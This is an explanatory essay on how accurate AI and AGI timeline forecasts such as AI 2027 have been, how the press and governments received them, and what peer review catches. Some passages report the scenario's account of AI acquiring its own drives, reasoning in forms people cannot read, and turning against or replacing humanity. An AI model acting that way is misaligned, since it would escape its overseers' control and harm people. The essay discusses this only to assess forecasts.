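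The institute's newer panel, LEAP, made a similar mistake about coding. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

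A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. If the 15 problems were a random sample of similar ones, the margin of error for GPT-5.2's score would run from about 15% to 58%. The 14% forecast was therefore probably too low, but "five years early" may overstate how much AI had improved.

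Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI progress. In AI Digest's survey of predictions for 2025, the average forecast for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the actual score was 81%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the combined forecasts as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public interest in AI. People who answer such a survey probably follow AI closely, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* presents the survey partly as a test of the worldview behind *AI 2027*. Some bold individual predictions missed by much more. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a prediction that AI would score 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2%.

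Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared how well several groups had forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and Todd himself also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests readers would have done well to assume that whatever those leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

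### Benchmarks are easier than the economy

Predictions about businesses, governments and jobs have a more mixed record. The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and its team grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the team counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if the partly right ones get half credit. In the latest batch of ten, two were fully right and five were partly right.

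With half credit, the 2018–2024 predictions about industry scored 75%, those about research 63%, those about hardware 44%, and those about geopolitics and investment 38% each. These groups are small, with only four predictions each for geopolitics and investment.

Many of the failed predictions were right about the direction but wrong about the timing. In 2023 the team predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this wrong a year later, but spending has since reached that level. The predictions come without probabilities, so the share that came true can't show whether the team was well calibrated. Getting half of them right would be excellent if each had seemed to have a one-in-five chance, but poor if each had seemed nearly certain. The team also grades its own predictions, and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial marks.

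Statements by prominent people show a similar contrast, though in a very small sample. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five as settled. The only correct one was about the mathematics olympiad. The misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Some economic forecasts have been too low, though. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted about half the combined revenue that AGI companies actually had in 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, a figure he now says was too low. The essay also predicted that AI would have no visible effect on economic growth by then.

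Revenue, jobs and economic growth can change at very different speeds, because companies can buy a tool long before they reorganise work around it. Forecasters seem to expect this. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about growth under different speeds of AI progress. Even assuming rapid progress, only AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year.

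### Does short-term accuracy carry over to AGI?

A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark score by extending the trend from this year's score. But nobody knows how far today's systems are from AGI, so a forecaster can get the trend right and still get the date badly wrong. Cotra's *Biological Anchors* was right that growing computing power would drive progress, but its date for AGI is about 20 years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten. That judgment is also a forecast, because it assumes that AGI will arrive well before the 2050s.

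Armstrong and Sotala drew on research showing that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. People who forecast benchmark results every year roughly meet these conditions. But AGI will arrive only once, and most people who forecast its arrival have had no feedback on their dates.

The same paper distinguishes progress through "grind", meaning large amounts of work and money, from progress that needs a new idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but they are poor at predicting when someone will have an idea. About half of the researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, being good at extending benchmark trends will not help much in predicting when AGI will arrive.

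Forecasters can improve their accuracy by using explicit models. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded from case studies that models do better than expert judgement, which fits the success of simple trend rules in the 2022 tournament. But forecasters who use a trend rule to date AGI must still judge what point on the trend counts as AGI.

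The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the rest, so their record gives little guidance on whose long-term view to trust. The comparison used forecasts of catastrophes, so it does not directly test forecasts of AGI dates. A more relevant question resolves in 2030, when the institute will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

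The 2025 grades for *AI 2027* do not cover its most important claim, that AI will greatly speed up AI research in 2027. The scenario's date for superintelligence depends on that claim. Most of the graded predictions describe trends that were already under way, so the scenario could have matched 2025 perfectly and still be wrong about that. METR's November 2026 estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing is much better evidence about the speedup than any of the 2025 grades.

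Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, but every AGI date that has already passed was too early, assuming AGI has not already arrived. Both can be true because AI can pass a test sooner than expected and still be unable to do most jobs. Anyone who moves an AGI date earlier because forecasters underestimated benchmark progress is assuming that test scores and general ability rise together. OpenAI's agents complete real research tasks far less reliably than one would expect from METR's chart, which is a reason to make that adjustment cautiously.

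## How have researchers, the press and governments received these forecasts?

*AI 2027* attracted far more readers than its authors expected. On AXRP, Lifland said the response was around the 90th percentile of his expectations and mostly positive, including from people who thought the scenario was wrong but worth reading. He was less pleased that so many readers focused on the exact year, which he thinks the title encouraged.

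### Alarm in November 2026

Warnings became much more urgent after METR published its report on Anthropic. Mother Jones collected several in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Kokotajlo described himself as "scared, sad, and angry". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Cotra said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Six months is unusually soon even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom expect the gravest risks in a few years.

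These opinions are not independent of each other. Cotra works at METR, whose report is the main new evidence, and she and Christiano are married. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and one of the report's authors turned down a job offer from Anthropic while working on it.

Later the same month, OpenAI published less dramatic evidence. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in the pace of its models' progress, although many of its staff use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The two companies may really differ, or one of the measurements may be misleading. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic removed so much from METR's report. Cotra herself has asked for far more concrete evidence, and of better quality.

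Naam compared the forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's records of real work and found a large gap. He calls the forecasters competent and honest, and in many cases "stunningly accurate", but thinks they should give up models they built before such records existed.

### Rejecting the date but valuing the scenario

In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (January 2026), Fazl Barez, who researches AI safety and governance at Oxford, disagreed with the timeline in *AI 2027* but thought the forecast had started important discussions about reducing the risks. His main worry is that people will slowly hand over their thinking. Someone who asks AI to draft an email today might later let it write and send all their emails according to its own values. That could happen without a superhuman coder, so a later date for AGI would not remove his concern.

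The scenario was partly meant to provoke disagreement. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quotes Scott Alexander as hoping that readers would find it totally wrong and write their own. Lunt, who thinks it is "way off", did so, publishing predictions that readers can check at the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project also planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Some people submitted scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed with the results, as he had hoped for more work that built on the original.

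### Fiction presented as analysis

Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, supports the aim of getting people to act on the risks of AI but calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He complains that it never explains how anyone would build OpenBrain's five increasingly capable systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5. Agent-2, for instance, improves by learning from data that other copies of it generate. Marcus accepts that this works in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. But nobody knows how to generate reliable data about, say, the effect of a 30% tariff on the world economy.

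This objection has held up well, and METR gives a similar warning about its Anthropic results, which come mostly from tasks that are easy to check. Marcus's own forecast has held up less well. In 2025 he expected agents like Agent-1 to remain "just a demo, still being debugged" for years, but by October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. His dismissal of the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 suggests he is no less sceptical now.

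The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are harsher. In *AGI* (2025), an episode of their podcast, they treated *AI 2027* as science fiction and accused it of hostility to China. Their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, calls the scenario "disguised fan fiction" posing as science or policy advice, and its polished website a deliberate attempt to influence policymakers.

Calling the scenario fiction doesn't show that its date is wrong, since any story about the future is invented. But Kokotajlo and colleagues can't defend it as only a story, because they write on their front page that their goal is "predictive accuracy".

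### Does detail make the story too convincing?

Marcus compares *AI 2027* to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described a politically active woman called Linda and asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was also a feminist. Most chose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail made the description more convincing but less probable.

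He then estimates the scenario's probability. If it needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance, the probability is about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus assumes independence for simplicity, but AI that could automate research would make several of the later steps much more likely. If the first step keeps its 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 0.4%, about 100 million times higher. Marcus's figure also covers the whole of the darker ending, in which AI replaces humanity with tame, human-like creatures, but AGI could arrive in 2027 without any of that happening.

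His better argument, in the same essay, is that one late step delays everything after it. For example, a scenario might have four steps, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking 18 (the numbers are invented). If the writer gives every step its most likely length, the scenario takes two years. But the chance of all four steps going that quickly is only 13%, and the median time is four years. A writer who chooses the most likely option at every step can therefore predict a date that is much too early.

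Lifland remembers giving the AI's goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, but he also thinks the team should probably have included more surprises, although critics would have attacked each one. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely option will never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 is 63%. This is a good defence of including unlikely events, but it doesn't answer the argument about delays, because surprises can slow progress as well as speed it up.

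On their front page, Kokotajlo and his co-authors give a more general reason for the detail. They say claims about the future are often too vague to examine, so they chose to be concrete, even though that meant describing only one of many possible futures.

### Do the models lend the story too much authority?

Marcus also suspects that the graphs and citations make the story look more scientific than it is. He calls the appendix on timelines thoughtful, but says it shows at most that superhuman coding could arrive in 2027. The rest of the story depends on many other things happening, such as AI acquiring drives of its own and turning against people.

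Lifland's account of the writing process partly supports this objection. The team made its forecasts of computing power early and used them in the scenario, along with its analysis of what goals AI might have. But the timelines forecast came too late to change the story's date, and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

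Some readers overestimated the model's role in *AI 2027*. The Independent called it a "study" and attributed parts of the plot to "the model". Anyone who believed that a model had generated the story would probably have trusted its date too much, especially before titotal and others found errors in the timelines forecast.

The *AI 2027* team wrote two endings, partly because it feared that a single one would make it look too certain. Lifland thinks that people who enter AI safety after reading the scenario have a clearer idea of what could go wrong than they would otherwise have had. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that the scenario's date is reliable.

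### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that AGI is a milestone. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also from April 2025, they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The magazine Prospect called the essay important, "if much less hyped" than predictions like Kokotajlo's.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three of the *AI 2027* authors, and Asterisk published it in November 2025. The paper defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do almost everything they can, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can produce this in a laboratory by making models bigger. They think that whether a system counts as AGI depends on its surroundings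 as well as its design, and that developing one would require long experience of real work, which limits the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The joint statement came out of a July 2025 workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both sides thought that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade, and disagreed mainly about whether it was likely to arrive that soon.

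All five had thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, not all of them still thought so. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which is a step in that direction but isn't conclusive. The joint statement had already predicted that partly automated research would go somewhat faster and that people would move on to the tasks AI couldn't do. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI mostly assists them.

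In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people committed to one of these worldviews will find it hard to understand the other. They are expanding the essay into a book planned for 2027.

### The AAAI survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) released a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, still used this figure in October 2026 to support a late date for AGI.

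The survey question was about a method, not a date. A researcher could doubt that bigger versions of today's models will be enough and still expect someone to find a better method soon. *AI 2027* assumes new methods too, including AI that never stops learning and AI that reasons in a form people can't read, so its forecast is compatible with the view of the 76%.

AI has improved a great deal since the AAAI survey. Mother Jones describes the leading models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. These improvements don't show that the 76% were wrong, because developers changed their methods as well as using more computing power. METR doesn't think faster growth in training compute explains the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If METR is right, that acceleration is compatible with the survey's majority view.

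Opinion may have shifted. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, only about half of the researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, compared with 76% earlier. But the poll was small and asked a different question, so the difference doesn't establish that opinion changed.

### Newspapers and the "delayed" forecast

The AI Futures Project's new model of December 2025 led to a series of stories in January about a postponed apocalypse. The Independent reported that 2027 had been the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding, with superintelligence following later that year, and that the new prediction for superintelligence was 2034. It also quoted a post by Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication and that his own was now around 2030. The article did not explain how these dates were related.

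As the team pointed out that month, such stories compared an old mode with a new model's output. Comparing medians with medians gives a much smaller change. The joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor lists these median dates for strong AGI:

| | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

The shift was two to four years, whereas a reader of The Independent could have subtracted 2027 from 2034 and got seven.

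Both sides could have avoided some of the confusion. The authors had added a note to the front page of *AI 2027* on 22 November 2025, explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were later. But the new model's website first showed results based on Lifland's inputs. Journalists attributed them to the better-known Kokotajlo, even though Lifland's name was on a label next to the graphs. The team later showed Kokotajlo's results instead.

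Voss repeated the error months later, in October 2026, reporting that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median was actually 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and about 2030 in January 2026, and by October he had twice moved his forecasts earlier.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus also read too much into the change. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade, and concluded that it was not coming during Donald Trump's second term. A median of 2030 makes arrival this decade about as likely as not. In early 2026, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo still gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

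Coverage of the November 2026 update was sometimes more careful. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration with its confidence interval, and added that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of test questions. It also warned that the share METR attributed to AI was a guess. But its one-line summary wrongly said that the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher had moved five months earlier. The five months measured how far the AI-driven speed-up was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by about a year and Lifland's by about three years.

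The forecasts also reached the American defence press. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on 19 November that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". A headline like that could mean a probability of 5% or 65%, and planners would treat those very differently.

### What governments have done with them

According to Marcus, US Vice President JD Vance claims to have read *AI 2027*. This is the best-known sign of political interest, and it shows that the scenario reached the White House, but not that it changed a decision there.

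Marcus argues that the United States built its whole national AI policy around the idea that AGI was imminent, and that the White House took the idea from podcasts that promoted *AI 2027* and refused to let him reply. He also reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry when he heard about the postponement. Marcus's main evidence is that officials repeat points from the scenario. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years when *AI 2027* came out, so officials could have picked up the same ideas from them.

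Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND review is addressed largely to US policymakers, advise against planning for a single date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the consequences would be so serious. Sarma and colleagues want officials to treat early AGI in the same way, and to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider their plans. They suggest two possible triggers:

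- AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.
- AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

The first may be close, since METR's latest 50% time horizon is about one work week and, at its current estimate of the trend, would double to two weeks in less than four months. But a 50% success rate on tidy test tasks is weaker evidence than reliable work on real projects, so officials would need to specify which one they meant.

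RAND's review also explains why officials have made little use of forecasts. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any particular policy would change that chance. Forecasts of what would happen under different policies would be more useful.

The revisions to *AI 2027* support this advice, because a government that relaxed when the dates moved later, in December 2025, would have had to reverse course within a year. Zvi similarly argues that a plan should allow for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and still work if it takes longer.

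In November 2026 some members of Congress called for much stronger action. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She and Senator Bernie Sanders both appealed to prominent people in the field rather than to a timelines model. Ansari was responding to a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence is arriving, and Sanders cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%.

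### How a forecast can change what it predicts

A forecast of when AGI will arrive can affect when it arrives. Investors who believe that AGI is near may give AI companies more money, which buys more computing power and brings the date forward. Governments that fear losing a race may do the same. Marcus thinks *AI 2027* has had this effect, even though its authors want to slow AI development. He says such scenarios are effectively free marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a plot about conflict between the United States and China strengthens hawks in both countries.

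He doesn't show that any investor or government spent more because of the scenario. The mechanism is plausible, but AI companies were already telling investors that AGI was near, so the effect of *AI 2027* would be hard to separate from that of their claims.

A forecast can also delay what it predicts, by persuading people to regulate. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date if governments do nothing, and a 10% chance if they intervene. If nobody publishes a forecast, governments have a 10% chance of intervening, so the overall chance of arrival is 46%. Now suppose that each percentage point in a published forecast makes intervention 0.4 points more likely. Publishing "46%" raises the chance of intervention to about 28% and lowers the chance of arrival to about 39%, which makes the forecast wrong. With these invented numbers, only a forecast of just under 40% would still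 be right after publication.

Few forecasters could estimate the public's reaction well enough to make that correction. The AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, but this only excludes reactions that delay AGI. If a forecast starts a race or attracts investment, forecasters still have to account for the resulting progress when predicting the date.

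The authors have also become more open about wanting to influence events. In 2025 they wrote that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation. Their later scenario, *AI 2040*, is partly a recommendation, because it shows the US government acting as they hope it will, and in their November 2026 forecast they call for a pause. If Congress imposed that pause, their forecast for 2027 would go untested.

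## What review do forecasts published outside journals get, and what does it catch?

Officials and reporters who use a dated AGI forecast usually have to trust that someone competent has checked it. Most of the well-known forecasts did have outside readers at some stage. Five cases show how much the arrangements differ:

| Case | Who chooses the reviewers | Are they independent? | Do they see the code? | Who can refuse to publish? | Time |
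|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, in a journal | An editor | Usually | If the authors supply it | The editor | 21 months from preprint to journal |
| Open Philanthropy's reports | The funder | Partly, since the funder commissions them | If the author shares it | The funder | Up to the funder |
| Drafts of *AI 2027* | The authors | Some are | Few looked at the model at all | Only the authors | During more than a year of drafting |
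| RAND's review of AGI forecasting | RAND and the authors | Partly, since some work at RAND | There was no model to check | RAND | At least two months |
| Public criticism of *AI 2027* | Critics choose themselves | Mostly | Yes | Nobody, as it is already out | One to two months for the first major criticisms |

### A journal

Because a journal can reject a paper, its authors can't simply ignore a reviewer's objection. But rejection matters less if the work is already online. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the survey by Grace and colleagues two years after they ran it, and by then other writers had long been quoting its 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence.

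By then the result was also old. AI Impacts had run its next survey ten months earlier, and those respondents gave 2042.

Review did not settle the main arguments about the survey's method either. Despite Adamczewski's 2024 analysis, the journal paper still combines the year and probability versions of the survey's question into one date, and it does not explain the gap between its forecasts for tasks and occupations. The reviewers may have improved the paper in other ways, but most journals keep reviewers' reports private, so readers can't tell.

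### Reviews that a funder commissions

Open Philanthropy commissioned and published outside reviews of some of its reports, including reports by Tom Davidson and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Readers can therefore see which objections the author left unanswered.

The weakness is that the organisation commissioning the review also decides whether to act on it. A commenter on *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, a forum post from May 2026, recalled that some of Open Philanthropy's reviewers were unenthusiastic and that Open Philanthropy did not always act on their comments. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good.) In his 2020 review of *Biological Anchors*, Roodman objected to its "ecumenical" approach, but Cotra kept her six hypotheses and their weights. An author can be right to reject a reviewer's advice,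 but publishing the review at least lets other people judge.

### Comments on drafts

*AI 2027* had far more readers before release than a journal article normally does. Its authors say that hundreds of people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the text. They also approached likely critics, including Marcus, who received the full draft with its supporting research but apparently read only parts of it.

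Almost all of this attention went to the scenario. The team shared its timelines forecast with everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario, but says almost none of them looked at it. The team also put only about 5% as much effort into the forecast as into the scenario.

The team asked a few people to review the timelines forecast, most notably forecasters at FutureSearch. But it mainly wanted their estimates for the inputs and did not specifically ask about the model's structure. It then made FutureSearch a co-author. Nobody raised the criticisms that titotal later made.

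When authors choose their own reviewers, knowing what each reviewer looked at is more useful than knowing how many there were. An outsider who heard that hundreds of people had reviewed *AI 2027* would reasonably have assumed that some had checked the model.

### Quality control at RAND

Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasting was checked more formally. Language models drafted most of it between October and December 2025, and the human authors corrected errors such as wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. Each co-author separately checked every reference, and RAND's quality-assurance staff reviewed the manuscript.

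The authors also thank 20 people for feedback, including Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan, who hold very different views on AGI. The review includes benchmark scores from 20 February 2026, so it was published at least two months after the main drafting ended.

These checks missed other mistakes besides the confused survey definitions mentioned earlier. Sarma and colleagues quote Armstrong and Sotala's finding that expert predictions of AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which AI Impacts had already traced to a misread spreadsheet. The quotation matches the original paper, so anyone checking it would have had to know about the later correction to catch the mistake.

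A footnote also repeats the common mistake of giving Kokotajlo's original timeline as about 2027. He is one of the people thanked for feedback, though he may have seen a draft without the footnote.

These mistakes don't undermine the review's main findings. Without the comparison between experts and non-experts, for example, it is still true that nobody has a track record of correctly predicting when AGI will arrive. But the mistakes show that careful reference checking can miss a discredited claim.

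### Criticism after release

Outside critics quickly found the most consequential faults in the *AI 2027* model. Peter Johnson's comments led to changes in the model about a month after its release, and titotal's critique followed a month later. Lifland said on AXRP that Johnson never wrote a big post about his findings, so part of this review is hard for others to follow.

titotal's critique had some checking of its own. Lifland read it for factual errors before it came out, although he disagreed with much of it.

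The AI Futures Project's $500 payments to Johnson and titotal were small for the work involved. A mathematician commenting on *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* said their last journal review had taken 10 to 15 hours, and that $300 to $500 would be a reasonable price for a review. titotal's critique is almost as long as the forecast it examines and includes about a dozen original graphs, so it must have taken much longer. A $500 bounty is unlikely to persuade a busy specialist to look for mistakes, though it may lead someone to report one they have already noticed.

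Corrections also reach fewer people than the original forecast. The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks of its release, before titotal's critique came out. Few of them are likely to have returned to read about changes to the model.

### The case for peer review

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that peer review would have caught such flaws before they spread. The authors could then have fixed the mistakes or toned down their claims, or a journal could have refused to publish. Peer review also gives readers a rough guide to which work deserves attention.

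Bouchard's main complaints about *AI 2027* are that it depends on its authors' intuitions and that, as critics have shown, the structure of its model largely determines the date, whatever the data. Most readers have neither the time nor the training to find this out, and they may assume that pages of supporting analysis are sound.

The May 2026 post similarly argues that outside experts could have prevented some errors in METR's study of time horizons and made METR describe the study's limitations better. It recommends paying such experts, ideally to review the research proposal first, when mistakes are still easy to fix. It also argues that better research would make organisations more credible to the policymakers and other experts they hope to persuade.

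In the discussion below the post, its author complains that METR guessed the human completion times for most of its longest tasks and did not disclose this until 2026. The second claim is too strong, because Kwa and colleagues disclosed in 2025 that 21 of their task times were estimates. But a good reviewer might have asked how many of the 21 were among the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

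METR's paper apparently went through peer review at NeurIPS. If it already contained the curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, the reviewers missed it.

### The replies

Several people objected that journals are too slow. One mathematician usually gets 60 to 90 days to review an article. Finding reviewers, revising the paper and waiting for late reviews extend the whole process to at least six months, and sometimes to years. By then, a forecaster may have changed the predicted date more than once.

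This is a good argument against sending every new date to a journal, but a model often lasts longer than the dates it produces. The AI Futures Project has used versions of its current model since December 2025. Reviewers could have spent six months on the model's structure while the team kept updating its inputs and dates.

Another commenter said that several effective altruist organisations had tried conventional peer review and found it disappointing, partly because relevant experts were hard to find. The commenter gave the example of a paper from MIRI, an AI safety research institute, recalling that publishing it took a long time, barely improved the work and brought little prestige. The commenter warned that this memory might be wrong.

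The pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, thinks that journals can make research worse because authors hide weaknesses to get past reviewers, who are unpaid, distracted and likely to share the authors' assumptions. dynomight adds that news of errors found later spreads mostly by gossip, and prefers the process that followed *AI 2027*, in which the authors published openly, a critic challenged the details, and the authors accepted some points and answered others. Zvi also regarded titotal's critique as a form of peer review.

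dynomight offers little evidence for this picture of journals, and guesses that peer-reviewed papers contain 10 to 100 times as many mistakes as people generally think. dynomight also admits to having no opinion on whether titotal or the *AI 2027* team was right, since forming a useful one would take at least a couple of weeks.

A reader of that post replied that machine-learning researchers already publish quickly and argue openly in much the same way, and that their field seems to work worse than the rest of computer science. Famous papers attract public criticism, but peer review gets at least a few experts to read the obscure ones.

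Even a famous project can receive uneven criticism. The *AI 2027* team says its critics concentrated on the timelines model and paid much less attention to the forecast of what happens after a superhuman coder is developed. Lifland considers that forecast the more important of the two.

The post calling for paid experts first recommended a paid review service that its author believed belonged to a major academic publisher. A commenter found no sign of any connection, and the author corrected the post. An expert reader could have prevented the mistake, but open comments led to its correction at no cost.

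### What reviewers find when the errors are planted

The argument depends partly on how many faults reviewers notice. Medical researchers have tested this by planting errors in manuscripts.

In a 1998 experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, randomly divided into five groups. Four groups covered every combination of named or hidden authors and signed or unsigned reports. The fifth received the paper in the usual way and did not know about the experiment.

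The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a 2024 review article. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made them significantly better at finding errors.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial with 607 reviewers from the *BMJ*, another medical journal. Some reviewers attended a training session, some received a self-study package, and the rest had no training. Over several months, the researchers sent each reviewer three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper.

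The average results, including those from the *BMJ* trial's abstract as quoted by the economist Chris Blattman, were:

| Paper | Major errors planted | Found by the average reviewer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 experiment | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| *BMJ* trial, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| *BMJ* trial, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| *BMJ* trial, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training reviewers may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

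Part of the explanation may be that reviewers spend little time on each paper. In the *BMJ* trial they took just under two hours per paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, far less than the 10 to 15 hours the mathematician described or the couple of weeks dynomight thought necessary to judge the *AI 2027* dispute.

### Would more reviewers help?

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, which makes it more likely that someone will notice an error. If three reviewers each had an independent 25% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. With ten reviewers, it would be 94%.

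But some errors are much easier to see than others. In the *BMJ* trial, more than 60% of reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments. On the first paper, they must therefore have found the other eight major errors less than 25% of the time on average.

Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing each of half the errors and no chance of noticing the rest (these numbers are invented). The average reviewer still finds 25% of the errors, but three reviewers together would find about 44%, and even a thousand would find no more than 50%. Roughly the same thing happened with *AI 2027*. Hundreds of people read it, but almost none of them opened its model, so they could not find the model's mistakes.

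### What the medical studies can say about forecasts

The experiments show that qualified people can read a manuscript and miss most of its serious faults. So peer review probably would not have reliably caught everything wrong with *AI 2027*, and a forecast published in a journal could still contain serious mistakes.

The results may understate what journals achieve, though. A reviewer who has found two fatal errors can recommend rejection without listing the rest. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, so some may have put in less effort than usual. The experiments also counted the errors that individual reviewers mentioned and did not measure what editors would have decided after reading several reports.

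Reviewers might catch more or fewer errors in forecasts than in medical trials. Medical reviewers know to look for biased randomisation because their field has agreed rules for running a trial. AGI forecasters have few agreed rules, and a single model may need a reviewer who understands machine learning, economics and statistics. But a reviewer can run a forecaster's code and change its inputs in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a clinical trial. The medical experiments are little guide to how many errors such a reviewer would catch, because they tested how people read manuscripts.

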